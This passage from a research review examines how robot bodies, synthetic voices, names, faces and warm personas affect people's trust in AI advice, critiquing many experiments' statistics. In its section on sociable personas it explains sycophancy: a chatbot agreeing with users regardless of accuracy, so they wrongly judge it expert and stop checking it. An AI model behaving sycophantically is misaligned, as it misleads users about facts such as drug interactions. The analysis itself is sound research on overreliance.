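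Size may be part of the explanation. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, suggests that people may react more emotionally to a robot in the room partly because it can seem bigger than one on a small screen. Holbrook and colleagues projected their robot at its full height, so the physical version had no size advantage. If size explains some of the earlier results, it makes sense that the effect was absent in this study.

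The robot's role may also matter. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues found that a physical body improved people's perceptions of a robot and could improve task performance, particularly when the robot was in a superior or subordinate role. The robot in the drone experiments introduced itself as a partner, so it had neither role.

Holbrook and colleagues note that the advantage of physical robots has not replicated consistently, and cite Natarajan and Gombolay's *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2020). In another experiment, Gombolay and colleagues gave nurses and physicians good and bad recommendations from either a robot or a computer. The participants accepted 90% of the good recommendations, and error rates were similar for the robot and the computer. When the quality of the advice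 changed during the experiment, people seemed to adjust better if it came from the robot. The robot's body therefore seemed to help people rely on advice appropriately, and the results gave no reason to remove the robot to reduce overreliance.

### Earlier findings on human shape

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) statistically combined 78 studies of humanlike robots, with about 6,000 participants, in a meta-analysis. They found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but they found no benefit for task performance. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the overall effect doesn't necessarily contradict the drone experiments, where a human shape made no difference.

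Other meta-analyses also don't measure reliance on advice. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combines 49 studies with 3,556 participants, but its outcomes are ratings on the Godspeed scales. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021) examines whether customers intend to use a service robot, which is closer to behaviour. In that analysis, the effect of humanlike design depended on the kind of robot and the kind of service.

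Even stated trust doesn't reliably rise with a more human body. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) showed people videos of someone interacting with a humanoid robot or a smart speaker, each with a more or less human voice. Both body and voice affected how humanlike the system seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnamurthy, 2021) did find an effect on trust in household robots, but only at the extremes of human resemblance. Participants in both studies only watched videos and filled in questionnaires, so they never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice.

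Studies of compliance, in which a robot asks or orders people to do something, do measure behaviour. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises several. Agrawal and Williams found that people more often obeyed a robot security guard when they perceived it as more humanlike. Other researchers made robots more humanlike and found no significant effect on compliance. These results are compatible, because people who are inclined to obey a robot may also be inclined to see it as humanlike, or the changes may have been too slight to alter how people saw the robots, as in the second drone experiment.

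The same summary also reports that a robot's credibility did not affect compliance, which fits the competence explanation less well. However, people can obey a security guard for reasons unrelated to whether the guard knows more than they do.

Robots that run on generative AI could change this picture because they can hold a real conversation, but there is little evidence so far on how their appearance affects whether people follow their advice. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants followed a robot's suggestions for reallocating resources in 22 of 36 attempts. They complied in 9 of 12 attempts when the robot wore clothes and had knowledge about itself, and in 6 of 12 when it had neither. The difference is only three attempts, and because the clothes and self-knowledge changed together, even a larger difference would be hard to attribute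 to one or the other.

### How the task may explain the disagreement

A robot's presence and human shape could easily affect whether people throw books away at its request without affecting whether they change their minds about what a picture showed. With the books, there is no obvious fact that the robot might know better. The person has to decide whether to go along with an odd request, and refusing may feel ruder when the robot is standing there. With the picture, the person wants the right answer and has to guess who is more likely to have it.

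Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that people may judge how well a robot's features fit the task. A machine with cameras looks well suited to identifying images, and a human face doesn't obviously make it more so. In a negotiation, or when someone wants to know what another person intends, a robot that makes eye contact and has facial expressions might seem to understand people better, so people might trust it more. In line with this, the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that humanlike design helped most consistently with robots in social roles.

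How hard the task is probably matters too. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a version with robots, by Brandstetter and colleagues, in which people did not significantly conform to the robots' opinions. In a different version, Salomons and colleagues found that people did conform, so robots can exert this pressure in some settings. The paper also describes an experiment in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. Adults who can see which line is longer have little need for a robot's opinion, whereas participants in the drone experiments were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so even a machine that showed its verdict in a text box could change their minds.

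People may also think that some questions are outside a machine's competence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether the robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some of them still thought that the robot was probably well informed, which suggests that they judged its competence separately for facts and for morals. None of those with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who went along with its advice gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. The advice may still have influenced them, because people can find their own reasons for something that an adviser has just suggested.

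The task explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing conflicting results, and the experiments also differed in their robots, participants and measures. A direct test would have people take advice from the same humanoid and the same talking machine on two tasks, such as identifying images and judging whether someone is bluffing. If people follow the humanoid more only when judging the bluff, and also rate it as better at that task, perceived competence would explain both the old and new results. If they follow it more on both tasks while rating the two robots as equally able, then its human shape influences them apart from how competent it seems.

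## Voices, faces and names

Most chatbots have no body, but designers can still give them a voice, a picture and a name. The drone experiments couldn't separate the effect of a robot's voice from that of its reactions to people's choices. Even on its own, a voice is hard to study because adding one changes several other things at once.

### What else changes when a system speaks

Suppose the AI system reads its wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin aloud. The user may find it more human than a text box, and perhaps more intelligent. The user also has to listen at the system's speed, and can't skim the answer or stop at the word "safe" and go back over the reasons, as a reader could. Unless the text appears as well, a spoken answer is also harder to check, because the user can't reread it or paste it into a search engine.

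The pace of speech and the effort of checking a spoken answer could increase reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the system. Someone who would check a written answer about a drug interaction may not bother to check a spoken one. Speech may also change how people ask questions. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people may ask a text chatbot many questions at once but ask a voice chatbot one at a time. So if users follow a talking assistant more often than a text one, its human sound is only one of several possible reasons.

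The best evidence that a voice makes a speaker seem intelligent comes from human speakers. For *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) filmed 18 business students explaining why their favourite employer should hire them, and recruited 162 visitors at a Chicago science museum to play the employer. Each visitor watched one of the videos, heard only its sound or read a transcript, and rated the student's competence, thoughtfulness and intelligence from −5 to 5, where 0 meant an average candidate. Ratings averaged 0.91 among visitors who heard the student and −0.70 among those who read the same words, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Those who heard the student also rated themselves more likely to hire them (4.34 against 3.06 out of 10).

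Schroeder and Epley got the same result when candidates wrote their pitches and other people read them aloud, so the effect doesn't seem to arise just because transcribed speech often reads badly. It held whether the speakers were trained actors or untrained adults. Professional recruiters also rated candidates more highly when they heard the pitches than when they read them.

Schroeder and Epley propose that changes in tone, rhythm and pitch let listeners hear that someone is thinking. In their earlier experiments, actors who read a speech with "little feeling or life" sounded monotonous, and listeners thought the speaker less thoughtful. Synthetic voices can imitate lively intonation, so a lively one may give the same impression of thinking where a flat one may not.

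Schroeder and Epley argue that people see the ability to reason as a defining feature of a person, so a voice makes a speaker seem more human partly by making them seem thoughtful. If a voice does the same for a chatbot, adding one is no better than adding a face at separating the effect of seeming human from the effect of seeming intelligent.

The video results are relevant to AI systems with a talking face. Visitors who saw the students as well as hearing them rated their intellect at 1.09, which was not detectably higher than the 0.91 for sound alone. The voice apparently accounted for nearly all of the effect on perceived intelligence. An animated face on a screen may affect people differently from a real face on film, and a face could still affect liking or politeness.

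### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The self-driving car also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice for some of its drivers, while the rest heard much the same script from the experimenter. Both groups heard a person talking, so the main difference was whether the voice belonged to the car.

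Near the end, another vehicle hit the participants' car in a crash that the researchers had made practically unavoidable. Drivers with Iris stayed calmer than drivers of the unnamed self-driving car by 0.68 standard deviations, as measured by heart rate and by how startled they looked to people who watched the recordings. But the drivers with Iris did not report significantly more trust in the car on the questionnaire.

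The pattern reversed when the unnamed self-driving car was compared with the ordinary one. People reported much more trust in the self-driving car, but the physical measure showed no difference. If both methods measured the same kind of trust well, their results should have agreed more. Staying calm during a crash is also different from deciding to rely on a machine, and a friendly voice may have calmed people without making them think the car drove any better.

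Mao and colleagues later adapted this anthropomorphism scale for the translation tool, and it measured perceived cleverness more than humanness. Drivers with Iris gave higher ratings, but they may have found the car cleverer, more human or both. Waytz and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw. They theorize that people trust a machine that seems to have a humanlike mind because it seems more competent, much as a patient would prefer a thoughtful doctor. If they are right, the two explanations overlap, because humanlike design increases trust by making the machine seem more competent.

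### Hearing a chatbot's answers as well as reading them

The experiment with Iris changed the name, gender and voice together. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes a much larger experiment that varied the voice separately from the wording. The 2,165 participants, all US adults, put 20 set questions about medications, health, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. The researchers had fixed the answers in advance. Half of the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. Within each half, some saw answers that began "Here's what I found" and others saw "Here's what the system found".

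The text appeared on the screen in both cases, so hearing the answer didn't make it harder to check. That removes one of the complications with voices, but the experiment may understate what happens with a smart speaker, which has no text.

Participants rated each answer for accuracy, for how risky it would be to rely on if it were wrong, and for whether they would check it with other sources. After all 20 questions, they rated the system as a whole. The results were:

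| Rating | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Higher | None detected |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medications, lower for careers |
| Risk if the answer is wrong | None detected | Lower for medications, higher for careers |
| Intention to check the answer | None detected overall | None detected overall |
| Trustworthiness of the system | None detected | None detected |

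The voice raised anthropomorphism scores only slightly, by about 0.17 standard deviations judging from the reported test statistic, and part of that rise may reflect perceived intelligence. Four of the five items came from the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, but the fifth ran from "incompetent" to "competent", a pair Godspeed uses to measure perceived intelligence. If a voice makes chatbots sound clever, as it made the business students sound clever, the score would rise even among people who found the system no more human.

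The effect on perceived accuracy was also small. If the model was coded in the usual way, the voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 21%. A participant with a 50% chance of giving a text answer the top rating would have about a 55% chance if they also heard it. The effect was weakest for answers about medications.

The statistics printed for accuracy are too precise to be right, however. The standard error for the voice's effect, which measures its uncertainty, is given as 0.0042. But participants differed a lot in how generous their ratings were (a variance of 2.44), and these differences alone imply a standard error of at least

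√(2.44 ÷ 2,165) ≈ 0.034

The same calculation gives 0.030 for the risk ratings and 0.039 for the intention to check, which match the printed values of 0.03 and 0.04. So the accuracy model probably contains a computing error. With a standard error of about 0.035, the voice's effect is still statistically significant. But the differences between topics, including the effects of "I" on accuracy, are much less certain than they look.

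The risk ratings don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern for "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* suggests, as speculation, that "I" may have made the system sound like an expert on medications but more subjective about careers. The results indicate that "I" can change how people judge an answer without making the system seem detectably more human. The effects are too small and too dependent on the topic to support a general claim that first-person wording increases trust.

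The intention to check is the rating closest to behaviour, and the voice hardly affected it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of a stronger intention to check runs from about 20% lower to 10% higher. People who heard the answers thought them slightly more accurate but were about as likely as other participants to say that they would look elsewhere. Stating an intention to check is very different from opening another website, and none of the participants had asked these questions out of real need.

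As in the Reddit experiment, a correlation poorly predicted the effect of the design. Participants who scored the system higher on anthropomorphism also found it much more trustworthy, but adding the voice raised anthropomorphism scores with no detectable effect on trustworthiness. The competence item may explain some of the correlation, or the voice may have changed anthropomorphism too little for any effect on trustworthiness to be detected.

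A later analysis, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of experiment to compare how 1,530 US adults of different ages rated a simulated language model. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, gave it lower ratings for anthropomorphism, trust and accuracy than older people did. Adding speech raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy consistently across generations. Having the model call itself "I" again had no general effect.

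Cohn and colleagues also found that baby boomers (aged 58 to 78) said they were more likely to check information about medications and health disorders, while the youngest group said they were more likely to check information about cooking. Someone's general scepticism about AI may therefore not reliably predict whether they would check an answer about a drug such as warfarin.

Neither experiment measured whether people followed advice. An experiment by Torre and colleagues (2018), summarised in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, did measure choices, though about money. People invested more with a system that had a standard southern English accent than with systems that had regional accents, such as Liverpool or Birmingham, but only when the system gave them favourable returns. The accent seems to have strengthened a good reputation but not made up for a bad one. That fits the competence explanation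 fairly well, but the experiment compared accents, and all of the voices were synthetic, so it doesn't show how having a voice affects people's choices.

### Four weeks with a voice chatbot

Participants in these experiments heard a voice for only minutes. Fang and colleagues studied longer use, asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not whether people took its advice.

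In this trial, emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. This could easily be confused with reliance on the chatbot's advice, but either can occur without the other. For example, someone can miss a chatbot without believing what it tells them about drug interactions.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. These advantages faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text. So the trial doesn't support a simple rule that people become more attached to a chatbot that sounds more human.

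The study also can't isolate the effect of the voice's sound. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each voice, which changed what it said as well as how it spoke. Comparing people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot also leaves out any effect a voice has by getting people to talk for longer. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, and people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it. If the voice caused the extra use, and the extra use caused some of the dependence, the comparison makes the voice look better than it was.

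### A photograph, a name and a way of talking

Unlike voices, faces and names don't control the pace of an answer or make it harder to check, so in those respects they are cleaner tests of humanness. Earlier findings on faces are mixed. According to *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Gong (2008) found that people trusted a computer more when it had a more humanlike face. Aubel and colleagues varied how human an adviser looked in a banking setting and found that perceived risk did not rise or fall steadily with human likeness. When Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines, people who felt powerless thought gambling riskier, while people who felt powerful thought it less risky.

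*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites both of those studies and tests a photograph, a name and a way of talking in a single experiment. Participants used suggested prompts to ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, and got a specific recommendation. The adviser had either a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, and was called either "David" or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote in either a friendly, conversational style or a distant, procedural one, and the two styles also differed in non-verbal signals such as pauses for thought. The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight combinations and analysed the answers of 1,256 of them.

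These features made the adviser seem only slightly more human. On a seven-point scale, the conversational style raised anthropomorphism by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20, though the photograph's effect was borderline statistically significant. The name had almost no effect, raising it by 0.007 points. The version with all three features scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machinelike one.

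None of the features had a detectable effect on trust. Reani and colleagues measured both cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on a feeling that the adviser is warm and cares about one's interests. Neither differed significantly among the eight versions.

But people who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more. Anthropomorphism had a correlation of 0.59 with affective trust and 0.39 with cognitive trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust only through users' perceptions. Even so, if the photograph makes an adviser seem human and seeming human increases trust, people who see the photograph should trust the adviser more.

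The experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust, though. Each extra point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.40 points more affective trust. If that link were entirely causal, the conversational style should have raised affective trust by 0.29 × 0.40, or about 0.12 points. The margin of error for comparing the two styles was about 0.13 points, so even with more than a thousand participants, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

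Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. The regression results make it possible to split the link between anthropomorphism and perceived risk into three parts:

total = direct + via cognitive trust + via affective trust

0.084 ≈ 0.120 + 0.218 × (−0.359) + 0.401 × 0.105

0.084 ≈ 0.120 − 0.078 + 0.042

The total means that someone who rated the adviser one point more human thought its recommendation 0.084 points riskier on a seven-point scale. The middle term is negative because people who found the adviser more human also thought it more competent, and people who thought it competent saw less risk. The last term is positive. Among people who thought the adviser equally human and equally competent, those who felt that it cared about them saw slightly more risk.

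According to the paper's abstract, anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk through both kinds of trust, but in the regression only cognitive trust has that effect. In a second analysis, which estimated all the paths together, cognitive trust was still associated with lower perceived risk, while the links from affective trust and directly from anthropomorphism were no longer statistically significant. The path through competence is therefore the best-supported part of the result, and it is closer to the competence explanation than the paper's title might suggest.

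People with less financial knowledge showed a somewhat different pattern:

| Self-rated financial knowledge (1–7) | Link via cognitive trust | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2.29) | −0.093 | 0.042, not significant |
| High (5.63) | −0.060 | 0.161 |

Setting affective trust aside, novices who saw the adviser as more human thought its recommendation slightly less risky, while people with more knowledge thought it riskier. Reani and colleagues suggest this may be because knowledgeable investors take an emotional tone as a sign of a sales pitch or weaker analysis. The difference in the first column is statistically clear but small. The difference in the second is less certain because it just missed significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.056).

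People who rated their financial knowledge higher felt more affective trust in the adviser (a correlation of 0.33) and found it more human (0.26). Anthropomorphism made less difference to their trust, but they started from a higher level, so this doesn't show that they are harder to win over. Their self-ratings may also partly reflect confidence.

All of these links involve ratings that people gave together at the end of the conversation, so the earlier warnings about cause apply. Also, no one had to invest. Someone may rate a recommendation as risky and still follow it because the possible return looks good, and a low risk rating may mean only that the recommended fund sounded dull.

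### "Alex" against a romantic partner

Although the name "David" made no difference, a name mattered a good deal in another experiment on financial advice. Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky ran that experiment as part of *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making* (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes their four studies.

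In the first, 301 people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and said whether they preferred a risky or a safe investment fund. Either their partner or an AI adviser then recommended the other fund, and participants rated how likely they were to follow the advice. This is close to a standard adviser experiment, except that the advice always conflicted with the first answer and participants gave a likelihood instead of a final choice. They were more willing to switch for their partner than for the AI.

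In the second study, 298 people got investment advice from their partner, an unnamed AI adviser or an AI adviser called Alex. They were as willing to follow Alex as their own partner, and less willing to follow the unnamed adviser. Affective trust explained this better than cognitive trust did. Perceived competence doesn't easily explain the result, because a name is no evidence of an adviser's skill. The study is some of the better evidence that humanlike features can make people more willing to follow advice by making them feel cared for.

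It is surprising that people were as willing to take advice from software named "Alex" as from their partner. "As willing" means that the study found no significant difference, and with about 100 people per group, it could have missed a moderate one. The other two studies confirmed that people preferred their partner's advice to an AI adviser's, but Dolan's account mentions the name only in connection with the second study. The preference for partners therefore has much stronger support than the effect of the name.

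The two experiments also differed in how much participants knew about the adviser. Participants in the study by Reani and colleagues held a conversation with it and could judge it by how it wrote. Those in Hermann and Alberhasky's scenario had only a short description, so a name made up a larger part of what they knew. If this explains the different results, a name should matter most when someone first comes across an adviser and less once they have talked to it. The comparisons differed too, since "bot#156" is also a label for an individual, whereas the other AI adviser had no name.

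Hermann notes that people may act differently when the consequences are real, and no one in these studies had a real inheritance at stake. Dolan doesn't say whether Alex's advice was good, since neither fund was the right answer. The studies therefore concern willingness to follow advice in general, and don't show whether a name makes people worse at rejecting bad advice.

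## Friendly and sociable personas

A photograph or a name stays the same whatever the user types. The rest of a persona comes out in conversation, and designers can change several parts of it separately:

- warmth: praise, empathy and concern for the user
- small talk: social remarks and follow-up questions that the task doesn't call for
- role: whether the system comes across as a tool, an expert, a friend or a companion
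- informal style: emojis, jokes, contractions and slang
- agreement: telling users that they are right

A system answering a question about ibuprofen and warfarin could open with "Great question!", ask how the user's bad knee is doing, call itself a health coach and add a smiley without changing what it says about the drugs. Agreement, however, changes the answer. If the user writes that the two drugs are surely fine together, a system that tends to agree is more likely to say they are. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy.

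### How agreement can raise reliance

People judge an adviser partly by comparing its answers with what they already believe, so they can come to rely on a system that agrees with them even if it doesn't seem at all human. Suppose someone is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. They think a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is right 90% of the time or a guesser that is right 50% of the time. An expert would agree with them 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a guesser 50%. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it agrees on five such questions in a row, the chance rises to about 88%.

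That reasoning is sound if the chatbot reaches its answers independently. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed all five times whatever it was asked, so its agreement is no evidence of expertise. The person now thinks it is probably an expert, and may follow its advice on a question they know nothing about. This fits the competence explanation, because the person would be following the advice because the chatbot seems competent, even though that impression rests on a misleading cue.

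Agreement can also stop people from checking an AI's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite evidence that people often don't fact-check results that confirm their beliefs. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, quote a participant who saw no reason to distrust a health chatbot: "The information I already knew matched with the information provided by it".

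The standard adviser experiment is badly suited to measuring the harm done by a system that always agrees, because the switch rate counts only cases where the system disagrees. Such a system does harm when people keep a wrong first answer that they would otherwise have corrected. To measure this, a researcher would have to compare how often people keep a wrong answer after the system agrees with it and how often they keep it when they get no response.

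### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on sociable design. The researchers first asked what makes a chatbot seem human to its users. In 2024, they had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% rated it intelligent and 75% rated it conscious.

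The last figure is surprising, since most of the Americans in Colombatto and colleagues' study thought ChatGPT had little or no conscious experience. The studies used different samples and asked different questions. Someone answering on a five-point scale may take "conscious" to mean little more than alert and responsive.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not human. They mostly wrote about how the conversation went:

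| What people mentioned | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's point of view | 24.4% |
| Speed of response | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Warmth, consciousness, morality or a soul | under 0.5% each |

These figures include both praise and complaints, so they show what people noticed but not which way it affected them. A very fast reply, for example, could make a chatbot seem less human. The figures are also rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, hardly anyone mentioned consciousness unprompted, though three-quarters ticked it when a questionnaire offered it.

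The second study used these findings to make a chatbot more or less humanlike. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and all of them knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers varied two bundles of features independently:

- Design: the humanlike version had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and gave fast, neutral, uniform replies.
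- Sociability: the sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Humanlike design alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Together, the two raised ratings by 0.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), about the sum of the separate effects. Ratings also rose on most of the other nine items, but not detectably for intelligence, competence or consciousness. The study is unusually useful for this report's question because perceived humanness rose while perceived intelligence stayed about the same.

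People also sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one. This may be partly because the follow-up questions invite a reply.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers used a trust game. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The number sent was tripled, and the AI then decided how many to give back. Someone who sends *x* points and gets *y* back ends with:

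100 − *x* + *y*

Participants gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received. They sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check that they had not missed an effect. It ruled out any effect larger than their chosen threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect. With about 600 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12. Stated trust did not rise significantly either.

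But sending money to an AI is not the same as following its advice. Unlike the warfarin case, the trust game has no factual question and no recommendation. Participants had to guess whether the AI would be generous, after learning that it aimed to maximise its own points, which is closer to judging its benevolence than its competence. The lack of any effect is informative, because a trust game is a good way to test whether friendliness makes people expect goodwill. It doesn't show whether the same people would have believed a wrong answer about drugs, because the chats were about things like cooking and were not designed to mislead anyone.

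Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed level because perceived competence did too. That fits the competence explanation, but no version of the chatbot seemed more competent than the others, so the experiment can't show that greater perceived competence would have raised trust. They also conclude that humanlikeness matters only in combination with perceived competence and shared purpose, but this is a hypothesis, and testing it would require a version that seemed more competent.

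### Differences between countries

The paper's title and abstract stress that effects differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design was associated with more engagement, more stated trust and a stronger sense that the chatbot was a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but no added sociability lowered stated trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wonder whether people familiar with humanlike machines are more likely to notice inauthenticity.

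These results are exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The analysis compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of them would still be statistically significant by chance. An effect that is significant in Brazil but not in Egypt also may not differ reliably between the two countries. It is plausible that design choices which build trust in one country undermine it in another, but testing this claim requires a larger study in which researchers predict the pattern beforehand.

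The overall result is much firmer, with two qualifications. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before they collected the data. They also did the work at Google, which sells chatbots and has an interest in the finding that humanlike ones are harmless. The data are public, so others can check the result.

### A warm chatbot that gave wrong answers

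Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth by asking 199 participants six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer appeared with each question and was wrong for three of them. Participants could question the chatbot further or search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

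About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. Both gave the same facts, but the warm one opened its answers with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

The effects of warmth are easiest to compare as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

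| Outcome | Odds ratio for the warm chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Agreeing with right answers | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| Agreeing with any answer | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |

If someone had a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, an odds ratio of 2.05 would raise that chance to about 67%. That would be a large effect for a few emojis and a compliment, but the interval is very wide, from 52% to 80%.

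Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a statistically significant effect only when the chatbot's answers were wrong (p = 0.030). But the estimate for right answers is almost as large and just misses significance (p = 0.057), so there is little sign that warmth works differently when the chatbot is wrong. The test of their original hypothesis, that warmth would increase agreement in general, also fell short of significance (p = 0.077).

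Warmth also did not detectably reduce the number of right answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one.

Another problem is that the model estimates the effect by comparing people who gave the same ratings for their own confidence, their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. They gave those ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth may have influenced the ratings. If a warm manner made questions seem easier for the chatbot, for example, adjusting for that would remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. It could also introduce differences between the groups that random assignment had prevented. A comparison without these adjustments would be a cleaner test.

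Perceived difficulty was much more strongly linked to agreement than warmth was. When people rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about 85% lower. This rating is roughly the opposite of perceived competence at the task. The link is a correlation, though, and people who had found a better answer elsewhere may have concluded that the question was too hard for the chatbot.

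Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked other sources, which seemed to depend mostly on habit. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues think warmth works subconsciously, partly because only seven people mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those held it against the chatbot. But the other 192 may not have mentioned warmth because it didn't affect them, so their answers are weak evidence that it works subconsciously.

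### Warmth in an argument with experts

The same researchers then tested warmth in *Personalized to Persuade*, this time on a decision with no right answer. 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for risks. Participants said whether they approved the budget and how confident they were in the experts' evaluation, then answered again after talking to an assistant that argued against the experts.

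The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, in either a warm or a neutral tone. For some people, it also explained the arguments in terms of their work or hobbies. Warmth again meant greetings, emojis and praise for the question.

Among participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Warmth didn't detectably change this switch rate. But the group had about 290 people, so the margin of error for comparing the warm and neutral versions is roughly 12 percentage points, and a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

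Warmth did make the assistant less persuasive when there was no personal tailoring. The warm assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tailoring without warmth had a similar effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one, which was the most persuasive of the four. The paper suggests that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but it didn't test either idea.

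The experiment therefore doesn't support the view that friendliness makes people give in. It also can't show whether warmth increases overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer.

### Companions, scientists and panels of advisers

A persona's role can come from outside the conversation, such as from an advertisement that calls a chatbot a companion. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

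People who saw the companion video rated language models as more humanlike and gave them higher scores for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62 in the other groups) and cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47). Because the video made AI seem more human and more intelligent by similar amounts, it is poorly suited to separating the two explanations. People who saw it also reported less trust in the models' output than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

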